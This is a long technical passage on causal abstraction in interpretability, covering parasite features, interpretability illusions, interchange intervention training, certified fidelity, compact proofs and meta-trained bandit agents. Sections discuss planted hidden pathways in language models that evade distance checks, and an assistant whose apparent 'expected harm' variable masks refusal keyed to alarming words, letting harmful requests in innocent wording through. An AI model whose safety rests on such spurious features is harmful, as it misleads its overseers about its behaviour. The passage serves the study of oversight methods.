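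Later layers of a language model sometimes compensate for a missing earlier component, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result strong evidence rather than proof. Llama could also hold a second copy of the carry elsewhere, represent it nonlinearly, or have finished using it before layer 20. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions on a learned carry subspace failed to support a simple causal account of carrying, and warns that such a failure does not show that the network lacks carry information.

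A further experiment kept the same inputs, but a change in the carry now had to add or subtract a number n between 1 and 9 instead of ten. No sensible method of addition works this way, yet the map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent for every n. The search would therefore have found a "carry" whether or not Llama had one. The variable for ten may still be real, since a method that accepts false variables can also accept true ones, but its high score is no longer evidence for it.

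### When gender appears to set a verb's number

Nobody knows for certain how Llama adds, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues also built a task in which the hypothesis is plainly false. In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number but not in gender. Their high-level model makes the verb depend on the subject's gender, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The one-billion-parameter version of Pythia follows the real rule instead.

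A thought experiment shows why a swap could suggest otherwise. Suppose a language model has an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as it would without it. A map can still pick out the direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping along that diagonal turns a difference in gender into a change of verb.

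The search found natural equivalents of the extra neuron in real models. With the two-coordinate map, swapping the "gender" variable strongly shifted Pythia's preference between singular and plural verbs on sentences held out from training. In Qwen2-1.5b, the same kind of map changed the odds by a factor of about 17 at the best layer, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two factors were similar, at 12 and 13, so a tester who used only rotations would have found the false variable there too.

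To separate faithful cases from spurious ones, Sutter, Yao and colleagues map the two-dimensional space that the search found. For each point in the space, they move the state of a randomly chosen prompt there and record how the output changes. For a real variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, each group of prompts already lies in the region that produces its own output, and the direction that separates the groups can line up with the direction that steers the output. For the carry and for gender, both groups lie in a central region where the output does not change. The groups are separated along one diagonal, and the regions that change the output lie along the other.

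The imaginary adding network has the same pattern. The misleading swap had an effect only because it replaced u and kept v, which combined values from two different additions. If the experimenter copies both u and v from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, s becomes 0, the value it naturally has for 18 + 11, and the answer stays 91.

### An older dispute about subspaces

Researchers had already argued about whether such results are mistakes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with one input, x, and three hidden units that hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero.

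With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the diagonal between the first two units changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would produce the same output, but here the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

Makelov and colleagues expect it to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 hidden units but only a 768-dimensional output. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state therefore have no effect on the block's output, so many directions can distinguish inputs without affecting that output. They tested this on the indirect-object task, using a block that earlier work had found to contribute little. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right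 name. A value above 100 means that the average preference reversed.

| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole state | −8 | 123.6 |

In the MLP block, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and the effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues swapped the whole state. In the residual stream, the effect survived both checks (there, "disconnected" means invisible to the three attention heads that contribute most to the output). So DAS can find a faithful direction, but its success doesn't show whether a given direction is faithful. In the MLP block, DAS could find an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

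In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part.

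The main example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is faithful. With the values 1 and 5 as before, removing the unit's disconnected part and swapping along what remains raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20 per cent of the way to 5, so Makelov's test would wrongly reject the unit.

That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. They add that Makelov's code restores it to length 1 and that this would make the problem worse. The opposite is true, because at length 1 the output is 5 and the whole effect survives. The illusory direction also keeps its whole effect at length 1, since the two directions are the same once the disconnected part is removed. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the faithful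 one. This small network therefore cannot show whether the test is sound, because the test weakens both directions without rescaling and passes both with it.

The rest of the reply is stronger. The direction in the MLP block changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, on a task that the model gets right 91.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that removes half of the preference still matters, because three of them together would change the answer. Their second experiment, on factual recall, learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction needs to support only a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer.

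*Parasite Features* avoids most of these objections, because the carry swaps succeed on nearly every test and the map learned from thousands of examples. The separating direction can also be useful to the model. Pythia needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", though not between "is" and "are". The steering direction can be active too, as it is whenever the subject is plural. Treating the gender result as a plain fact about how Pythia works would imply that Pythia makes verbs agree with gender, which it never does.

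### Looking for the wrong pathway

Grant and colleagues include the subspace illusion among their *divergent representations*, the unfamiliar states that swaps can create. They stress that whether such a state is harmful depends on the claim. An unnatural route to the output is harmless if the claim is only that an experimenter can control the output, but harmful if the claim is that the network normally works this way.

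Measuring how far a swapped state is from natural ones may not reveal a parasite feature. After the gender swap, the state might resemble one that Pythia reaches naturally from a plural subject, but never from this sentence. To test distance measures on cases with a known answer, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt but can change a model's output after an intervention. Switching them off shows which swaps relied on them.

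When a model contained pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, DAS readily found them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successful swaps worked mainly through these planted pathways rather than the model's own mechanism. Two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying these swaps there, because the false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

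Liu and Chen use a better check. They force every later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. This worked well for pathways that drive single neurons out of range, but much less reliably for those where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. A parasite feature that uses a naturally active steering direction might well be of the second kind.

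In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful swaps depended on neurons outside their range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught no more than 2.6 per cent of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural. There were some grounds for suspicion in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions, about 30 per cent of its few successes on subject–verb agreement depended on neurons outside their range.

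### If the variable were expected harm

The remaining experiment in *Parasite Features* involves the variable closest to one that an agent model might contain. Llama is given a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and classifies its sentiment as positive or negative, which should depend on the adjectives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the label depend on the noun instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives not used to train the map, swapping the topic made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other label.

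Testing the map on new words did not expose the false variable, because the map had not memorised its examples. The separating direction already distinguishes food from entertainment in general. Comparing the network with a randomly initialised copy might not help either, because the copy would probably have neither of the directions that the map joins.

Suppose that a theorem applies to agents that refuse any request whose expected harm is too high. A tester finds a subspace for "expected harm" in an assistant, swaps its values between harmful and harmless requests, and sees refusals become compliance and compliance become refusals. The assistant may still refuse only because of certain alarming words. In that case, one direction would separate harmful requests from harmless ones, another would steer towards refusal, and only the map would connect them. The assistant would then comply with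 a harmful request in innocent wording, even if its activations represented the harm, whereas the agent model predicts that it will refuse.

Deleting the subspace would be an obvious check. If the assistant still refused the same requests, that would count against the agent model, just as the 98.8 per cent result counts against the carry, though in both cases other components might have compensated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues could recognise the gender variable as false because they knew English grammar, but nobody has comparable knowledge of whether an assistant's refusals depend on expected harm, which is what the test was meant to find out.

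Making this mistake about a "goal" could have practical consequences. If the prompt states the goal, a parasite feature could combine a direction that records the goal with a direction that changes the action. An engineer who edited this "goal" to make the system safer would see the intended change in every test, but the process that normally selects the system's actions would be unchanged.

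## A digit-reading network and the step from test scores to guarantees

In the cases so far, researchers searched a trained network for the variables of a high-level model. Another approach is to choose the high-level model first, decide where in the network each variable should be, and train the network until it fits. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced this method, called *interchange intervention training*, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They tried it on *pointer-value retrieval*, a task with handwritten digits in which one digit determines which of the others to report. Researchers have since used a version of the task to study how much they can conclude from the tests they have run about the tests they haven't.

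### Training a network to fit a causal model

Interchange intervention training keeps the alignment map fixed and changes the network's weights by gradient descent, whereas DAS adjusts the map and keeps the weights fixed. Both methods use interchange interventions as training examples and the high-level model's predictions as the correct answers. If the training error is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network.

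A tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1 shows the effect of one training step:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.

The network answers correctly on all four inputs, since the sum is 1.05 for (1, 1) and at most 0.55 for the others. The high-level model stores x₁ and x₂ in separate variables, which should correspond to h₁ and h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, replacing h₁ with its value from the source gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network then outputs "false", although both variables of the high-level model are now true. Six of the 32 swaps fail like this, so IIA is 81.25 per cent. A single training step on one such swap raises the two large weights by about 0.05 and slightly lowers the threshold. After that, all 32 swaps succeed, and the network still answers correctly on every ordinary input.

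In the digit task, each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The high-level model has a variable for each digit, and Geiger and colleagues matched each variable to one quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. They kept some digits out of some positions during training (for example, the top-right digit was never 1, 2 or 3) and used the missing combinations to test whether the network had learned the general rule.

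The table gives the results in per cent. "Rearranged images" means ordinary training with extra pictures that the researchers made by moving digits between pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 20.6 |
| Rearranged images | 99.4 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange training, same position only | 99.4 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 16.9 |
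| Interchange training, any position | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |

The full method, in the last row, also swaps activations between positions, for instance from the top-left quarter into the top-right. These swaps make sense because all four variables hold a digit from 0 to 9. Without swaps between positions, the network matched the high-level model after 99.5 per cent of swaps between training images but only 16.9 per cent of swaps between test images. A high IIA on one set of inputs therefore need not carry over to another.

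Accuracy can also be high when IIA is low. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, adding rearranged sentences to the training data made a BERT model almost perfectly accurate but left its IIA very low. Interchange intervention training brought both to about 100 per cent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used this method, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes. Developers could in principle train a recommender to fit an agent model in the same way, instead of looking for one after training. They would still have to show that the fit extends to users outside the training data.

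### Sixty-four explanations of the same images

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler digit task to examine what we can learn about a network without intervening on it. Each image contains three digits in red or green ink, and a digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. One of the digits is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is small and the right digit if it is large. The correct answer is "yes" if the selected digit is large, regardless of ink color.

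The networks reduce each digit to a single bit and compute the answer from the three bits. Nobody has to search for an alignment map, because each bit is one unit. The open question is what the bits record. An auditor has 5,000 images to go on, and in all of them the large digits are red and the small digits are green. Four rules fit everything the auditor sees:

| The bit records | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
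|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ink | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large and red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the two middle columns, which never occur in the auditor's images. Four rules for each of three digits make 4³ = 64 candidate high-level models.

Five of the networks were trained on images with the same coincidence of size and ink, and their accuracy on new images of that kind was 100.0 per cent. But they had learned to go by the ink, so the intended model, in which every bit records size, mispredicted their answers after 52 per cent of the interventions that made at most two changes to an image, each to the size or ink of a digit.

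The 52 per cent comes from counting the possible interventions. Six features can be changed (the size and ink of three digits), so there are 6 ways to change one and 15 ways to change two. If the left and right digits are the same size, a network that uses size and a network that uses ink disagree after 10 of these 21 interventions. If the two digits differ in size, they disagree after 12. The average is 11 out of 21, or 52 per cent.

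More images of the same kind would not help. Suppose two candidates both fit the auditor's images but disagree on a share s of the interventions. The auditor sees the same images whichever candidate is true, and so reaches the same conclusion. Wherever the candidates disagree, that conclusion is wrong about at least one of them. The auditor's error rates for the two candidates therefore add up to at least s, so at least one rate is s/2 or more. The candidates that differ most disagree on about 71 per cent of the interventions, averaged over images. So for any auditor who only observes, there is some network about which the auditor will be wrong at least 36 per cent of the time.

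Ordinary image networks had the same problem. After training on 60,000 such images, they made no errors on new ones, but they got half their answers wrong when a single feature changed. That error rate fell to 3 per cent when one in ten training digits had the other ink. Evidence that breaks the usual pairing of size and ink helps, and an auditor can get it by editing images.

### Certificates for interventions nobody ran

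The procedure that Khanzadeh and colleagues propose starts with all 64 candidates. It runs the least resource-intensive intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results on the network, then discards every candidate that predicted the wrong one. It repeats this until no permitted intervention can separate the candidates that are left. If one of the original 64 describes the network correctly, it will be among them, and any others will make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. Those predictions are therefore correct, even for interventions that nobody ran.

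With image edits of up to two features, the procedure never needed more than six interventions. No method can guarantee fewer, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 cases. In 53,496 runs on networks that matched a candidate, every certificate was correct. The saving is modest here, because an auditor could simply run all 21 available interventions, but it grows with the size of the problem. In a version with 4,096 candidates and edits of up to three features, random testing needed more than ten times as many interventions as the procedure.

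All this depends on one of the candidates being right. To see what happens otherwise, Khanzadeh and colleagues built ten networks in which the pointer's bit records its size but has no effect on the answer, because the part that computes the answer gets its information about the pointer through a second pathway. The auditor could now also set the bits directly. According to all 64 candidates, flipping the pointer's bit makes the network use the other digit, but in these networks it does nothing. The procedure still stopped and issued a certificate every time, and with up to two changes, all the certificates were wrong. The procedure runs only interventions on which the candidates disagree, and they all agreed about flipping the pointer's bit. A probe would not have revealed the problem either, because the bit does record the pointer's size.

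Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 93 per cent of the false certificates. An auditor of agents needs a similar check, because they may compare many agent models with different beliefs and utilities, rule out all but one, and conclude that the remaining model describes the network even when none of them does.

### Average error and worst-case error

The digit networks either matched a candidate or did not. A large network will rarely match any simple model exactly, so testers need a definition of a near match. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the distance between the two results that must match in an exact abstraction. For an intervention i and an input u,

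error(u, i) = distance[τ(Run(L_i, u)), Run(H_ω(i), u)].

The high-level model is an *approximate abstraction* with error α if this distance is at most α for every input and every permitted intervention. If α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average the error. If some inputs are more likely than others, one can average over inputs and take the worst case only over interventions. One can also average over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never produces that pattern, so the case deserves little weight.

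IIA is more lenient than any of these because it averages over both inputs and interventions. Suppose a recommender agrees with its agent model after 999 of 1,000 swaps, and after the other one it shows a post that gets four fewer clicks than the model's choice. Its IIA is 99.9 per cent and its average loss is 0.004 clicks, but its worst-case loss is four clicks. A theorem about what an agent does on average might still apply to this recommender, but one about what an agent never does would not. The amount of error allowed has to come from the theorem itself.

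The result also depends on how one measures distance. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher, who may give some variables no weight. IIA gives weight only to the output. A small error in the network can also become a large one after translation. In the hand-built circuit for matching pairs, an output of 0 means "yes" and an output of 0.01 means "no", so an error of 0.01 in one number reverses the answer.

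### No failures in 3,000 tests

Testers who run a random sample of swaps can only estimate the error. If the network fails on a share p of all possible tests, the chance of seeing no failures in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

After 3,000 random tests without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Twenty tests without a failure give a limit of 14 per cent, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests. Even at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a recommender could fail a thousand times in a million recommendations.

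The limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The hand-built circuit would pass 3,000 tests on whole numbers from 0 to 100, but its failure rate on random numbers between 0 and 1 is nearly seven times that limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, likewise warns that an intervention that successfully steers one model may not work on another model or in another setting.

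The calculation also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance and chose the cases at random. In practice, testers look at the results as they come in, stop when the evidence seems good enough, and concentrate on cases where they suspect a failure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid under these practices.

To deal with early stopping, Asiaee replaces the usual confidence interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each test. The probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95 per cent, so the tester can stop at any point. One way to construct the sequence works like a series of bets. To test whether the failure rate could be m, the tester starts with a capital of 1 and, before each test, bets that it will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the rate were m.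 If the rate is m, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, so the tester can reject m as soon as the capital reaches 20.

Asiaee adjusts the size of the bet as results come in, up to a limit of one half. If the bet were one half throughout and no test failed, the capital after n tests would be (1 + m/2)ⁿ. For m = 0.2 per cent and n = 3,000, that is just over 20, so the tester can rule out failure rates of 0.2 per cent and above. With a sample of fixed size, the limit would be 0.1 per cent. A simpler confidence sequence, which ignores how little the results vary, gives a limit of 5.8 per cent for the same data.

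The method for targeting suspected failures draws tests from two sources. In most of the experiments with it, 70 per cent of the tests come from the distribution that the tester declared at the start, and 30 per cent come from wherever failures seem likely. The tester then weights the results so that the estimate still refers to the declared distribution. For example, if the mixture makes a swap three times as likely as the declared distribution does, its result counts a third as much. Targeting helps find failures, but it can increase the number of tests needed to certify a good abstraction, in one case from 64 to 131.

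The network in that case recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and compared the two versions after swaps between images. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being part of the swap, the versions agreed 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, they agreed only 68.9 per cent of the time. Each figure measures the simplified network's fidelity only for its own distribution of swaps, so anyone who reports a certified score has to report the distribution of interventions with it.

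Certification also took few tests in the language model GPT-2 Small. For the indirect-object task, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 attention heads from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. Certifying that this restored at least 95 per cent of the model's normal preference for the right name took 357 tests. But as Asiaee acknowledges, the method addresses only the error from using a finite sample. It does not establish whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure, so a parasite feature that passes nearly every swap would also receive a strong certificate.

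### Two inputs that always agree

A wrong abstraction can pass even exhaustive tests, as a network with two inputs shows. The inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. A hidden unit h copies x₁, the output y copies h, and x₂ has no effect. Suppose the only inputs under consideration are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

The high-level model is a chain of three variables, A → B → C, in which each copies the one before. We can match A to x₂, B to h and C to y, although x₁ is the more natural match for A. Every test still succeeds. For example, on the input (0, 0), setting h to 1 makes the network output 1, and setting B to 1 makes the high-level model output 1. The worst-case error is zero, so the abstraction is exact, yet it attributes to x₂ an output that x₁ produces. On the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 but the high-level model predicts 0.

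The complaint concerns the inputs that were tested. Even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the high-level model has the wrong cause, and its error on (1, 0) follows from that. One reply is that every abstraction depends on the range of inputs. For any network, one can construct another that behaves identically on all the tested inputs and differently on one more, so no finite set of tests could guarantee what happens on new inputs. That is true, but it doesn't answer a complaint about the tested inputs.

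One can also keep the abstraction and add the condition "x₁ = x₂". There is a good case for such conditions, because networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones. All the predictions are then correct, though x₂ still isn't the cause. That would matter for some uses of the abstraction, such as applying the theorem about control incentives, whose definition separates a post from the opinion it normally produces.

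A test of a recommender could easily have the same problem. If none of the posts in the test changes anyone's opinion, each user's opinion is the same before and after the post. A tester could then match the agent model's "opinion after the post" to activations that encode only the opinion before it, and every swap would succeed. The tester would wrongly conclude that the recommender predicts changes of opinion.

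A stricter definition proposed by Lorenz and Tull might help, because it matches the individual mechanisms of the two models as well as the results of interventions. It should reject the match between A and x₂, because no function in the network computes h from x₂. The more direct remedy is to vary the two inputs separately, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did with size and ink. That requires someone to suspect that the two might vary independently, and to be able to create examples in which they do.

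### Proofs that include the weights

A proof can cover every input in a specified range, so its result has no sampling error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Each network has a single attention head, the component that determines how much information to copy from each position. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much as 45. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, which in practice means the largest.

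Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a program, given the weights of any network of this type, returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on a particular network's weights. The more operations the run takes, the longer the proof. The table shows averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
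|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of the network into three pathways | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| More of the explanation of how each pathway works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the one that runs every input, because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the least favourable order. The shortest proof in the table replaces more of the calculation with the explanation, and is less accurate because the explanation is not quite complete.

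The terms that the explanation leaves out look like noise. On ordinary inputs they are small and hardly affect the answer, but a proof has to allow for them all shifting the output towards the wrong answer at once, unless someone can show how they combine. This worst case grows quickly as components are added. One short proof that used a cruder way of limiting these terms guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. An explanation can therefore do very well on average and still support almost no guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter limits, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

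These proofs concern accuracy, not causal abstraction, and the longest one requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues note, however, that their template works for any score with a formal specification, and agreement with a high-level model after a swap would be such a score. Such a proof would contain the network's weights, so a proof checker could verify the theorem and also the claim that it applies to the network for the stated inputs and swaps. This would take much more computation. Even inputs of four numbers below 64 give about 280 trillion pairs of base and source, so the proof would have to be short.

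Researchers have extended the approach in small steps. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later proofs cover networks trained on modular addition and other group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better limits. The paper identifies the need to write these proofs by hand as the main obstacle to larger models, and explores deriving them from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with a smaller range of inputs. They take an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, and prove that it holds for every input within a set distance. For an agent model, such a guarantee would cover situations close to one already examined.

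## Bandit-playing networks compared with the Bayes-optimal agent

The high-level models tested so far add numbers, compare pairs or read digits, and none of them is an agent. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) compared trained networks with a textbook agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It reported that the networks behave almost exactly like this agent and compute in much the same way. The evidence for the similarity in computation did not come from interchange interventions, which the study did not use.

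### Coins and slot machines

In the simplest task, each episode has a new coin with an unknown bias. Before each of 20 flips, the network gives the probability of heads. Its weights stay fixed after training, so anything it learns about a coin must be in its memory, the numbers it carries from one step to the next. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because training produces a network that can itself learn.

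If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal agent predicts heads with probability

(heads + 1) / (flips + 2).

The ideal agent's estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 before the first flip and 4/6, or 2/3, after three heads and one tail. The order of the flips doesn't matter. Twenty flips can produce about a million sequences, but the agent needs to distinguish only 21 possible totals of heads and tails.

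Ten of the 14 tasks were prediction tasks like this one, with coins, three-sided dice or continuous quantities. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, slot machines with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. Here the ideal agent has to choose as well as predict, and sometimes it should pull the lever that looks worse. Suppose one lever has won 7 times in 13 pulls and the other is untried. Their estimated chances of winning are 8/15 (53 per cent) and 1/2. With two pulls left, starting with the familiar lever wins 1.07 times on average, while starting with the untried one wins 1.10 times, because a win there would be a reason to pull it again. Looking ahead over a whole episode takes too much computation, so Mikulik and colleagues used *Gittins indices*, precomputed scores for each lever. (These are exactly optimal only for play without a fixed end, so for 20 pulls they are strictly an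 approximation.)

Mikulik and colleagues trained ten LSTMs for each task, with 64 numbers of memory for prediction and 512 for bandits. They compared the networks with the ideal agent on predictions for the prediction tasks, and on rewards for the bandit tasks because several policies can be equally good. On both measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this, because the training objective favours Bayes-optimal behaviour. It had also predicted that the networks' memory would track the same statistics as the ideal agent, which matching behaviour cannot establish.

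### Translating memory into counts

To test the structural prediction, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if some map, φ, translates every state of the second into a state of the first, such that the translated states give the same outputs and change in the same way. For the coin task, φ might translate the network's memory, s, into counts of heads and tails. If x is the next flip, the requirement on changes is

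φ(network update of s after x) = ideal update of φ(s) after x.

Suppose φ translates the current memory as three heads and one tail, and the next flip is heads. On the left side of the equation, the network updates its memory and φ translates the result. On the right side, the ideal agent adds one to its count of heads. Both sides should give four heads and one tail, and both systems should predict heads with probability 5/7. If the two sides always agree, φ *commutes* with updating. The equation has the same form as the definition of exact transformation, except that the next observation is the only thing changed.

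Mikulik and colleagues reduced each memory to its *principal components*, the directions in which it varies most. They kept as many components as the ideal agent has statistics, between two and four, and these accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variation. They then trained a small network on 500 episodes to serve as φ and tested it on 500 others. They did this in both directions and measured how well the translated states and the resulting outputs matched.

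Translating network states into ideal states worked very well on both measures. In the other direction, the states usually matched, but the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the ideal agent in the same state, but may put the network in two different states. Because a function gives only one output for each input, a map trained to minimise squared error would produce a state near the average of the two, and the network might predict poorly from that state.

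This asymmetry is compatible with causal abstraction, which requires a map only from the detailed model to the simpler one and allows that map to discard information.

### Why this is not yet a causal abstraction

The successful direction is weaker evidence than it appears. The flips determine the ideal counts, so any map that recovers the right counts at every step also commutes with updating. Comparing the states therefore amounts to training a probe for the counts, and if the probe is accurate, comparing the outputs repeats the behavioural test. A network that stored the whole sequence of flips and looked up the right prediction would pass both comparisons.

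Mikulik and colleagues found that training often made no significant difference to how well the states matched. They attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large random network tends to give every history its own memory state, so the counts can be recovered even though the network has not learned to use them. The few principal components are no better as evidence of learning, because in 10 of the 14 tasks they accounted for more of the variation before training than after.

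Mikulik and colleagues did intervene on the network in one way. To get outputs in the weaker direction, they set the main components of its memory to values translated from the ideal agent, set the others to their averages, and read the network's next output. Some of the mismatch may come from those averages, which could put the network in a state it never normally reaches. The researchers did not let the network continue from the implanted state, which matters because different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. A single head gives a prediction of 2/3, and so do three heads and one tail. The predictions differ only after a further flip. If that flip is a tail, they become 1/2 and 4/7.

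An interchange intervention could test the counts one at a time. Suppose the base input is three heads and one tail, and the source input is one head and two tails. If the ideal agent stores heads and flips, replacing its number of heads gives it one head in four flips, and it predicts heads with probability 1/3. If it stores heads and tails, the same swap gives it one of each, and it predicts heads with probability 1/2. The textbook describes both as the same agent, but they are different causal models. A network that had memorised sequences might have no separate part to swap. Without such a test, the study supports the claims that these networks behave optimally and that their memories contain the right statistics, but not that they use those statistics to predict or choose.

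One NeurIPS 2020 reviewer also pointed out that most of the paper's tasks involve only prediction, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of filtering data. The meta-reviewer doubted that studying tasks with a known exact solution reveals much about problems of real significance. Such tasks are hard to avoid, however, because the comparison needs a computable ideal agent.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) later used the same test to compare training methods on two-armed bandits. The network matched the ideal agent's beliefs more closely, in both directions, when it also had modules trained to predict what it would observe than when it was trained for reward alone.

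### When a state can count as a belief

Mikulik and colleagues knew which beliefs to look for. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with only a machine and ask whether its states can consistently represent any beliefs at all. Their central idea is an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each state a probability distribution over some hidden variable. It comes with a model of how the hidden variable produces the machine's inputs. For a hidden variable h that never changes, such as a coin's bias, the two are consistent if every input x moves the machine to a state with

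new belief in h = old belief in h × P(x given h) / P(x).

This is Bayes' rule, with each belief corresponding to a physical state of the machine. If the model gives an input zero probability, the rule does not restrict what the machine does next.

A machine that counts heads and tails satisfies this condition in at least two ways. One is the belief already described, in which the coin could have any bias. In the other, there are only two possible coins, one that lands heads three quarters of the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. If both are equally likely at first and heads lead tails by k, the belief in the heads-biased coin is

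3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

| Heads and tails so far | Any bias: chance of heads next | Two coins: belief in heads-biased coin | Two coins: chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 and 8 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

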